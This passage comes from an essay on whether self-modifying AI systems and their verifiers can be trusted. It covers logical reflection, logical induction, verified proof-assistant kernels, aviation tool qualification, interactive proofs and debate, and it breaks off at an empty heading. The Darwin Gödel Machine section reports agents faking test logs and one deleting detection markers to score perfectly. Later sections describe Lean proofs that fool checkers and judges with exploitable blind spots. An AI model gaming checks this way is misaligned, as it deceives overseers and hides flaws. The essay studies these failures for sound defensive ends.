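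Willard's theories avoid this because they don't assume that every pair of numbers has a product, and some don't assume that every pair has a sum. They use subtraction and division instead, which never give a result larger than the numbers they start from. They can still prove every universal theorem of PA when it is rewritten in these terms. Gödel's argument fails without the assumption about products, roughly because it has to combine proofs into longer ones. Joining two proofs more or less multiplies their code numbers, so a theory that can't prove that the product exists can't prove that the longer proof exists.

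There isn't much room for this. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, sorts theories by the operations that they assume always give an answer:

| Operations assumed always to give an answer | Can such a theory prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|
| None, not even x + 1 | Some can, for ordinary proofs |
| x + 1 and x + y | Some can, but only for a restricted kind of proof called semantic tableaux |
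| x + 1, x + y and x × y | No natural theory can, for either kind of proof |

The restricted proofs in the second row lack the rule that derives Y from X and "if X, then Y", so they can't build on earlier theorems. Pudlák and Solovay showed that a theory can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs only if it leaves out even the claim that every number has a successor.

Some of these theories also prove a limited reflection principle. If the theory proves a claim, then the claim holds when "for every number" is read as "for every number up to x", provided that x is "tangible", meaning that somewhat larger numbers also exist. The theory proves full reflection for existence claims, because they contain no "for every number" to restrict, but it can't do so for all universal claims.

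This reverses the usual order, in which existence claims need the stronger assumption. The standard argument for universal claims turns any counterexample into a proof of the claim's negation, but in Willard's theories the code of that proof may be too large to exist.

For a machine with a known lifetime, a guarantee about tangible numbers could be enough. The greater loss is that the theory can prove less about programs. It can't show that a program for multiplying two numbers always gives an answer, so it is a poor tool for proving that a server always replies. Willard concedes that the theories are awkward. He wanted to explain how people can find the confidence to reason at all if no conventional theory can assume its own consistency. Outsiders who rely on one of these theories still need to assume that the conventional theory behind it is consistent.

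### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a different approach, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors gave the language a symbol P for the probability that the system itself assigns to a sentence. They required that for every sentence X and all fractions a and b,

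if a < P(X) < b, then P("a < P(X) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, though not of their exact values. This imprecision keeps the liar sentence from producing a contradiction. Let X be equivalent to "P(X) < 0.5". If P(X) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of X, which would make P(X) equal to 1. If P(X) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that X is false, and P(X) would be 0. So P(X) is exactly 0.5, but the system can't tell whether P(X) is 0.5 or slightly below.

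A fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post introducing the result, cautions that the theorem doesn't show how to compute it. A more serious problem for safety is that P can be very confident of something false, because the procrastination paradox returns. Suppose agent n presses the button unless P gives a probability of at least 99% to F(n + 1), the statement that agent n + 1 or a later one presses it.

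1. If P(F(n + 1)) is below 99%, then P is certain of this, and so certain that agent n presses. P(F(n)) is therefore 1.
2. If P(F(n + 1)) is at least 99%, then so is P(F(n)), because F(n + 1) implies F(n).
3. So P(F(n)) is at least 99% for every n. Each agent leaves the button to the next, and nobody ever presses it.

Raising 99% to 99.9999% makes no difference, because the scheme guarantees that the system knows what it believes, but those beliefs can still be wrong. A deadline helps, as it did before.

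### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. Every day, a theorem prover for the theory T prints more theorems, and the algorithm assigns a probability to each of a growing list of sentences. The paper treats the probability of a sentence X as the price of a share that pays $1 if X is true.

The algorithm's prices have to withstand traders. A trader is a program that quickly works out an order for each day, and the order has to vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, judged against the theorems printed so far. A "logical inductor" is a computable series of prices that no trader of this kind exploits. The construction works as follows:

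1. List all the traders. For each trader and each whole number b, scale down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than $b.
2. Combine them into one "trading firm", which gives the k-th trader with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and lets it in on day k. If any trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
3. Each day, look for prices at which the firm's order can't make money. Because the order varies continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices lead the firm to buy only at $1 and sell only at $0. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.
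4. The firm's total winnings then stay below $1 for ever, so no trader exploits the market.

A logical inductor comes to trust a theory T in a bounded sense, without a proof. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to T having no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. The same holds for any other consistent theory, including much stronger ones. But the probability it assigns to T being consistent at every length stays strictly between 0 and 1, because T can neither prove nor disprove this.

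This differs from the mistake in PA*. A logical inductor over PA always assigns some probability to Search halting eventually, but its probability that Search halts within f(n) steps goes to zero. If a shutdown routine has to wait for Search to halt, the inductor's probability that the power will go off within any period someone can specify also goes to zero.

A logical inductor also trusts its own later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a replacement for "if I prove X, then X is true". Roughly, if the inductor learns that it will later give X a probability above p, it gives X a probability of at least about p now. For example, if it learns that it will later be more than 95% sure that an update is safe, it is at least about 95% sure now. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because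 a sharp threshold would fail for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 50%". Learning that the later probability is 50% or more would show that this sentence is false.

Self-trust of this kind relates an agent's beliefs at one time to its beliefs at another. Other theorems relate the beliefs to the truth, but mostly through averages. If the inductor can learn how earlier cases turned out before judging the next one, the average difference between its probabilities and the truth goes to zero. A single catastrophic mistake, or a series of increasingly rare mistakes, doesn't affect this average in the long run.

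All these guarantees hold only in the limit. Someone could replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense and the series would still be a logical inductor, because the definition depends on what traders can earn over infinite time. During those days, it could assign 99% probability to "this update is safe" for every harmful update. Users therefore can't infer how reliable a system is on any given day from the fact that it is a logical inductor.

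Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long users must wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence X and every margin ε, a day after which the price of X stays above 1 − ε if T proves X. We could then decide whether T proves X by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of X. The second looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one calculated for ε, on which the price is 1 − ε or less, which would show that T does not prove X. One of the searches always succeeds, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide provability in general, so the supposed program cannot exist.

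This doesn't rule out useful bounds for particular kinds of sentence, and finding some would make the theory much more relevant to safety. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Logical induction describes an agent's beliefs but not how it should act on them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from decisions. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They wanted to prove that certain agents never strictly prefer self-modifying actions. Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but nobody had turned this into a positive result.

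Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent responds to an observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together, as one policy, rather than choosing each response separately as in UDT 1.0.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only fairness, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without changing the agent's code. By fairness the two policies are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that modifies it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled every response in advance never has to trust a later decision. A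 realistic agent can't foresee everything its successor will do.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic, but an agent using it has trouble coordinating its own choices. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it picks red, so it might do better by rewriting itself to use UDT 1.1. The first theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore rules out such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each response in it also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent already thinks its decisions are good.

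Their last theorem uses weaker coordination but allows only modifications that fix a single response to one other observation. Suppose an agent is considering such a modification, which would force response r. The proof compares it with leaving the code alone:

1. By fairness, the modification is worth the same as an action that looks identical from the outside, given that the agent will choose r anyway.
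2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of an action now and a response to the other observation.
3. By an assumption called "faith in joint argmax", the agent expects at least as much if all it knows about the other response is that it belongs to the best pair.
4. By a coordination assumption, the response in the best pair is also the one that looks best when considered alone.
5. The agent knows that it uses UDT 1.0, so it already expects to choose that response. Some action that leaves the code alone is therefore at least as good as the modification.

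The argument now depends mostly on the assumption in step 3, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent with limited computing time usually can't know this, and a longer search may turn up a better or worse result than it expected. The assumption plays a role for decisions somewhat like the one soundness played for proofs, since it lets the agent rely on the result of a computation it hasn't done yet.

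Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches and hope to base a more realistic version on logical induction. The limit problem is worse there, because UDT acts on the beliefs an agent starts with, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Even a complete theorem would show only that the agent keeps its decision procedure, and an agent with harmful goals would have just as little reason to change.

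### Tests in place of proofs

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies itself without proving theorems about the changes. They considered the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system tries the changes out and measures the results on coding benchmarks.

The system keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and the code that controls how it works. At each step it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to create a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its benchmark score. The system keeps agents with mediocre scores because they sometimes lead to better ones.

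Over 80 steps, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents developed better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to generate several solutions and choose among them. No proof-based self-improver has achieved comparable results.

However, a benchmark score is an average over tasks. The system tested its agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks at a time. If a change caused serious harm in one task in 10,000, the chance of seeing that harm in 200 randomly chosen tasks would be about 2%.

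The agents could also satisfy a check without doing what it was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the language model sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. They asked the system to fix this, and scored the agents with a function that looked for special markers in the logs. Although instructed not to tamper with the markers, one agent removed them, which left the function with nothing to detect and gave the agent a perfect score. The researchers discovered this by reading the record of code changes.

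Later systems have changed how the search works but still rely on tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025 and co-written by Schmidhuber, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent's own score turned out to be a poor predictor of how much further it could improve. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues described "hyperagents", which can also rewrite the procedure that generates their modifications. As a system becomes able to rewrite more of itself, its safety depends more on the tests and on preventing the system from tampering with them.

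## The view that soundness is earned by engineering

Since the 1970s, people who build proof assistants have had to protect a checker from the programs whose output it checks. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs, and most of its code searches for proofs by whatever methods work. Its builders keep the checker small, publish its code, encourage other people to rewrite it from scratch, and prove as much about it as they can. They don't claim that a checker can establish its own soundness. On this view, a safety argument may assume that its verifier is sound if people have done this work, and it should list the assumptions that remain.

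### Kernels

The kernel accepts or rejects each proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a verification project in Lean, explains that nobody has to trust the rest of the software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

Many proof assistants enforce this through their programming language. This is called the LCF approach, after Edinburgh LCF, a system by Robin Milner and his colleagues. The language has a data type called "theorem", and only functions in the kernel can create objects of that type. HOL Light, a small proof assistant by John Harrison, has ten such functions for its basic rules of inference. One takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns s = u. Users can write programs that call these functions millions of times. Paulson (2017), a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, notes that such code does not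 compromise correctness. A buggy program may crash or prove something its author didn't want, but it can obtain a theorem only through the rules.

The de Bruijn criterion, another safeguard, requires a prover to output its proofs in full so that a much simpler program can recheck them. Harrison observes in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that LCF-style provers come close to meeting it. Their proofs exist only while the kernel carries out each step, but a simple change makes the kernel record the steps. Without such a record, users depend on the programming language's type system to stop other code from forging theorems.

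Lean and Rocq (known as Coq until 2025) store every proof. In both systems a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the expression's type and checks that it matches the statement. This can involve running programs, because one type may contain "2 + 2" where the other has "4". HOL Light's kernel does almost no such evaluation and has only about 400 lines of code.

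### A proof assistant that checks itself

Even 400 lines can contain a mistake. In 2006 Harrison set out to prove HOL Light's kernel correct, and used HOL Light to do it because that was the system he knew best. Gödel's second theorem rules out an ordinary HOL Light proof that the whole system is consistent, so he proved two similar results:

- HOL Light without its axiom of infinity is consistent. This proof uses ordinary HOL Light.
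- HOL Light with all its axioms is consistent. This proof uses HOL Light plus a new axiom, I, about the size of sets.

Without the axiom of infinity, HOL Light's logic has a very small model, with only one individual object and the two truth values. It has four functions from truth values to truth values, sixteen functions from those four to truth values, and finitely many objects of every further type. Ordinary HOL Light can describe the whole model.

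If the logic includes the axiom of infinity, a model needs an infinite set such as the natural numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL Light can't prove that any single set is large enough to hold all of these, so Axiom I asserts that one exists. ZF set theory proves that such a set exists, so anyone who accepts ZF already accepts the axiom. Axiom I is a weaker assumption than the existence of inaccessible cardinals, which Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) needed when they built on Harrison's work.

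Harrison's result for the whole of HOL Light shows more than consistency. The numbers in his model are the ordinary ones, so if HOL Light proves that a shutdown routine eventually cuts the power, the routine will cut the power. But this conclusion is only as reliable as HOL Light plus axiom I, the theory in which Harrison proved it. If that theory were like PA*, consistent but wrong about what eventually happens, it could prove that HOL Light is right even if it isn't.

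Harrison accepts that someone could call both results pointless, since neither shows in ordinary HOL Light that all of HOL Light is consistent. He replies that they cover most of the errors people worry about. Almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input, x, and return a fixed value that is also named x but has a different type. If a careless substitution gives the two variables the same type, they become the same variable, and the function returns its input.

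A more awkward objection is that a bug in HOL Light could have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks a bug nobody had met elsewhere is unlikely to turn up in precisely this proof. That reply is good when a person wrote the proof in good faith, but weaker if the proof came from an AI system with a reason to deceive. His other reply depends less on good faith. HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle, which implements a similar logic but has a very different internal design.

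Harrison left out the rules for defining new constants and types. He translated the kernel's code into logic by hand, and the translation only approximates some features of the programming language, such as exceptions. He also assumed that the compiler, operating system and hardware work correctly.

Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, show more exactly where a stronger theory becomes necessary. They use Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle based on higher-order logic, to study a copy of the core of that logic. Plain Isabelle/HOL proves that the statements "there are at least n individuals", for every n, are jointly consistent. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, and a large enough finite model makes those true.

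The axiom of infinity states that some function sends different individuals to different individuals but misses at least one. No finite set has such a function, so no finite model satisfies the axiom. To prove that the logic stays consistent with this axiom and the axiom of choice, Benzmüller and Kirchner assume a universe of sets with seven properties. Each type in their model lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers, so the construction appears to need only a small part of ZF. Isabelle has checked all their theorems, but these theorems are about the logic, not Isabelle's code, where a bug could still let a false theorem through.

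### Down to the machine code

Other projects have extended such proofs to the program that actually runs. Milawa, the subject of Jared Davis's 2009 thesis, is a prover that can replace its own checker. It starts with a simple checker whose proofs are very long. Before installing a more capable one, the user has to prove in Milawa that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of X, the original checker would accept some proof of X. Davis built a series of checkers this way, each more convenient than the last.

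Löb's theorem doesn't block these upgrades. If T is the theory that the original checker implements, the user has to prove "if the new checker accepts X, then T proves X", which is weaker than "if the new checker accepts X, then X is true". The upgraded system proves nothing that T couldn't already prove, so the upgrades can continue indefinitely without loss of strength. The agents that Fallenstein and Soares studied need to conclude X itself, because they have to predict what will happen in the world.

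However, an upgrade rule of this kind needs more than a consistent theory. If T were PA*, it would prove that PA* is inconsistent and that an inconsistent theory proves everything. It would therefore prove that every statement has a proof in PA*, which meets the condition for installing a checker that accepts anything. The condition is the mixed claim that for every proof the new checker accepts, a proof in T exists. If T is Σ1-sound and proves this claim, the claim is true.

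Davis and Magnus Myreen dealt with this by using a separate prover, HOL4, which is an LCF-style relative of HOL Light. In a 2015 paper, they proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of Lisp in its kernel implement that logic correctly. They combined this with a proof about the machine code of the Lisp system that Milawa runs on. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on that system, never reports a false statement as proved. The theorem depends on HOL4 and on a formal description of the processor.

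Candle does the same for a full copy of HOL Light. Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, describes how the proof gets from the logic to the machine code:

1. Ramana Kumar and colleagues had written a version of HOL Light's kernel as functions in HOL4's logic, and proved that it accepts only valid steps.
2. A tool translates these functions into a programming language called CakeML. For each translation, it also produces a proof that the program computes the same results as the original function.
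3. The CakeML compiler turns the program into machine code. The compiler has its own proof that it preserves a program's behaviour.
4. A separate argument covers everything outside the kernel, including programs that users type in while Candle is running. Most LCF-style systems rely on the language's type system to stop these programs from forging theorems, but Candle's developers proved directly that they can't.

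The correctness theorem in *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) states that every fact the checker's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. This covers two steps of a safety argument, from the checker's acceptance to the existence of a proof, and from the proof to the truth of the statement. The theorem assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists. The developers of Candle's kernel wrote this assumption into the theorem itself, where readers can see it, whereas Harrison had added an axiom to his prover. Users also have to trust that HOL4 checked the correctness proof properly and that the real processor and operating system match their formal descriptions.

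### Checkers for Rocq and Lean

The logics of Rocq and Lean are harder to verify because checking a proof involves computation. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a type checker for Rocq that Matthieu Sozeau, Yannick Forster and colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq. It compares types by running the programs in them until they finish, so its correctness proof assumes that they always finish. This property, normalisation, would also imply that Rocq's logic is consistent. If False had a proof, running that proof to the end would give a fully evaluated proof of False, and no such proof exists. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent Rocq therefore can't prove normalisation for its own logic, and the MetaRocq team takes it as an axiom.

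With that axiom, the team proves that the checker accepts an expression exactly when Rocq's written rules allow it. The latest journal version, from 2025, describes the change as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. The proof establishes checker soundness and leaves theory soundness to other arguments. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, noted further gaps. MetaRocq assumed the correctness of the component that checks whether recursive definitions terminate, a component that had caused soundness bugs in the past. At that time, MetaRocq also lacked features needed to check Rocq's standard library.

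Lean4Lean is Carneiro's checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 59 minutes on a computer where the official C++ kernel takes 45. Carneiro couldn't prove that the checker always terminates, because computation in Lean's type theory sometimes runs forever. He therefore makes the checker give up after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. The limit can make the checker reject a valid proof but can't make it accept an invalid one, and it is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

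Unlike Candle, Lean4Lean is so far useful mainly as a second opinion. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent relative to ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, but Lean 4 has features that this proof doesn't directly cover. He later found an error in his proof of a different property, unique typing, which requires any two types of the same expression to be equal under Lean's rules. The consistency proof can avoid this property, but a proof that the checker is correct needs it in some form, so Carneiro listed it as a conjecture in 2024. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), which translates Lean proofs so that a different system can check them, also depends on unproved properties of Lean's types. Work to prove them for the whole theory was still under way in September 2026.

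Lean4Lean closely follows the code of the official C++ kernel. Carneiro found that most of the bugs and oddities in one were also in the other, so he hopes that a correctness proof for Lean4Lean would be strong evidence about the C++ kernel too. Until that proof exists, the similarity is a disadvantage, because a second checker is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

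Even with a verified kernel, a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it loads, and some of these can bypass the kernel and add unchecked "theorems". The tool lean4checker catches this by rechecking everything in the compiled file with the kernel.

Rechecking can't show that the theorem is the one the user wanted. Rute (2025) posted a two-line example in the Lean community's chat. The first line redefines "+" on natural numbers to mean multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is valid because 1 × 0 is 0. The file passed lean4checker, and Lean's usual commands for displaying a theorem and its axioms showed nothing wrong. Rute expected AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to find such tricks and use them repeatedly.

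The tool comparator addresses both problems by starting from a file that the user trusts:

1. The user writes a "challenge" file containing the definitions and the statement, with the proof left blank. The user also lists the axioms that a solution may use.
2. Someone else, possibly an AI system, submits a solution file.
3. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
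4. It checks that the exported statement, along with every definition it depends on, matches the challenge, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. The kernel then checks the exported proof in a separate process, where the solution's programs can't interfere. An independent checker called nanoda, written in the language Rust, can check the same data.

Rute's example would fail at step 4, because "+" means addition in the challenge file. The list of axioms also matters, because an extra axiom can make anything provable. In another post, from December 2025, Rute estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

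At that point Rute considered comparator a beta version at best. By July 2026, the release notes for Lean (2026) called it the recommended way to check proofs that might be dishonest. LeanParanoia does less. It looks for known tricks without needing a trusted challenge file, but its documentation warns that it can't guarantee soundness and advises checking critical proofs against a challenge. Running the kernel in a separate process protected against one bug that month, but another could be exploited even with comparator. Lean's developers urged anyone facing malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

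### How much belongs in the kernel

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, favours a small trusted kernel combined with independent checks. In *Lean*, a talk from March 2026, he described a general-purpose AI model that had translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. People are unlikely to read every line of such a proof, so they depend on whatever checks it. De Moura answers that Lean can export the proof and anyone can check it with a different program. After the kernel bugs of July, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent kernels and more testing and hardening.

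Paulson drew a different lesson from the same bugs. His post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, begins with a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda had accepted the refutation. It came from Kumar, whose work on verified kernels led to Candle. Paulson stressed that he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he asked why Lean's kernel has to do so much. In his view, only systems that store proofs "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel".

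Commenters on Hacker News explained why storing proofs makes the kernel more complex. If the system has to record every step of a long calculation, the stored proof becomes enormous. Lean and Rocq avoid this by letting the kernel do the calculation, so the proof only has to name it. The kernel then needs rules for recursive functions and the data types they work on. An LCF-style prover can calculate one small step at a time and discard each step, which keeps the kernel simple but makes long calculations slow. One commenter added that Rocq and Lean users also want proofs to contain programs they can run, while another doubted that anyone uses proofs that way.

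Lean's history gives Paulson's argument some support. Lean 3 dealt with nested data types, such as trees whose branches form a list of trees, by translating them into simpler types before they reached the kernel. The translation was slow and didn't cover every case, so Lean 4's developers moved this work into the kernel. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. The Lean 4 kernel has had several, and the one behind the Collatz "refutation" was in its handling of nested types. Lean 4 also has more users, and people now have AI tools to help look for bugs, which may explain part of the difference.

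Independent kernels can't remove this kind of complexity. Anyone who writes a new kernel for Lean 4 also has to implement nested types, and a rule that one programmer found hard to get right will probably be hard for the next. More kernels help most with mistakes particular to one programmer. A simpler logic would help with the mistakes that everyone tends to make, but existing Lean users would have to accept slower checking or rewrite their libraries.

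Candle's developers instead added a fast calculation rule to the kernel and proved the rule correct. Abrahamsson argues that this gives both speed and safety, so the size of a kernel matters less once it has a correctness proof. Doing this for Lean is much harder because the proof would have to cover nested types, computation that may never stop, and the type properties that nobody has yet proved.

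### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft engineers have formal rules for how much evidence they need before they rely on a verification tool. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they have to qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required activity unless someone verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how. The required effort depends on what could go wrong if the tool failed and on how much other checking the engineers would drop by using it.

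| What the tool does | Qualification level for the most critical software |
|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, and so could insert an error | TQL-1, the strictest |
| Checks the software, and its results justify reducing other checks or safeguards | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and could only fail to detect an error within its own task | TQL-5, the least strict |

The requirements for a proof checker therefore depend on how people use it. If a company proves that its sandbox is secure and still runs all its usual tests, the checker belongs in the bottom row. If the company uses the proof to justify skipping tests or removing a runtime monitor, the checker moves up a row, and the company needs more evidence that it works. Qualification also covers only a specific version of a tool in a specific project, so a team that updates the kernel has to consider whether its old evidence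 still applies.

An AI developer could adopt most of this directly. In a safety case, the claim "the checker accepted the proof" would come with a record of which version of the checker ran, what would happen if it were wrong, and which other safeguards the developer removed because of it. But DO-330 addresses whether a tool could miss an error in its intended use, and treats errors in the software as accidents. It doesn't cover how the tool performs when the author of a proof is trying to make it fail.

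## The view that an overseer needs only a low error rate

A human reviewer or an AI judge has no kernel to inspect and no theory to prove sound. Many proposals for overseeing AI therefore allow the overseer to accept a wrong claim sometimes, as long as the probability is small. These proposals are modeled on interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

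Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, its methods are meant to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. How reliable their judgement has to be depends on the method.

### Completeness and soundness error

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that their colours differ. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they don't, the prover has to guess and is right half the time. After 20 rounds, the probability that a false claim goes undetected is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

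Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define the two properties that a verifier of this kind needs when a model answers questions:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with a probability of at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

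The guarantee holds even for the hardest question and the cleverest prover, because the only randomness is in the choices made during the conversation. A false-acceptance rate, by contrast, holds only for wrong claims from a stated source. The verifier can also reduce the soundness error from s to sᵏ by running the whole procedure k times with fresh random choices and accepting only if every run succeeds.

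### Blind spots

Now suppose that the balls are the same colour, but one has a small scratch that the woman hasn't noticed. The prover can use the scratch to tell them apart and pass every round. More coin tosses don't help, because the calculation assumed that only colour could distinguish the balls.

Human and AI judges can go wrong in both ways. Imagine 1,000 wrong safety reports and two reviewers. Anna is careless and has a 10% chance of approving a report each time she reads it, whatever she decided before. Ben is careful but doesn't understand one kind of flaw, which occurs in 100 of the reports.

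| Readings that must all end in approval | Wrong reports Anna approves, on average | Wrong reports Ben approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 100 |

A test in which each reviewer reads every report once gives both an error rate of 10%. Only Anna's rate falls with repetition.

AI judges seem to be more like Ben. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had two open-weight models grade the same olympiad proofs up to seven times. The share of proofs on which a model always gave the same verdict fell only slowly with more gradings. This suggests that little of a model's error is random, so asking the same model again would correct few of its mistakes.

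Asking a different model may not help much either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems that share weights, data and training processes may produce more correlated outputs than people do.

### Self-proving models

Interactive proofs apply most directly when a person can write the verifier as a program. Amit and colleagues train a model to give an answer and then convince such a verifier that the answer is right. Their example is a student who knows that a model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks but wants to know whether its answer to a particular question is correct. A verifier can check that answer, whereas the benchmark score only measures the model's average accuracy.

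For some tasks the verifier is very simple. A model that claims 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 can add that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 21 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of the two numbers also divides 21, so none can be larger.

Amit and colleagues show that if a verifier with soundness error s accepts a model's answers to a fraction β of the questions from some source, the model is correct on at least a fraction β − s of all the questions. If β is 95% and s is one in a million, the model is correct on at least 94.9999% of them. The guarantee for individual answers is more useful for safety, since the verifier accepts any particular wrong answer with probability at most one in a million, whatever model produced it.

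All this depends on someone having written the verifier and proved that its soundness error is small. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this and similar work uses hand-crafted verifiers, not learned ones. Interactive proofs exist for a very large class of mathematical problems, but nobody can write one for "is this research plan wise?", because the question has no formal definition of a correct answer. Nobody has proved a bound on the soundness error of a trained model used as the verifier. One of Amit and colleagues' training methods rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts, and versions of it are now in wide use, but the guarantee carries over only to those whose verifier has been proved to have a small soundness error.

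### Debate

For questions that need human judgement, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system to find flaws in what the first one says. Both systems are trained to win. They each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time and for which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, even if it takes exponentially long.

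For example, two debaters can settle how many primes there are up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion:

1. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range.
2. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks a half that he says is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half in two and gives new counts, and Bob chooses again.
4. After 30 halvings, a single number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime, which decides the debate.

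The judge does some additions and one primality test, but the theorem requires the test to be right on every number the debaters could reach. Suppose the judge's only mistake is to think that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Its error rate on randomly chosen numbers is about one in a billion. Alice can claim one prime too many and put the extra one at 91. Her other counts are all correct, so the only false count Bob can challenge is the one at 91, where the judge sides with Alice. She therefore wins every time. If she told the truth, Bob could beat her by challenging her about 91.

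Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. For real debates they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say experiments must test in each setting. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four, but the judge still made many more mistakes than the theorem allows.

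### Doubly-efficient debate

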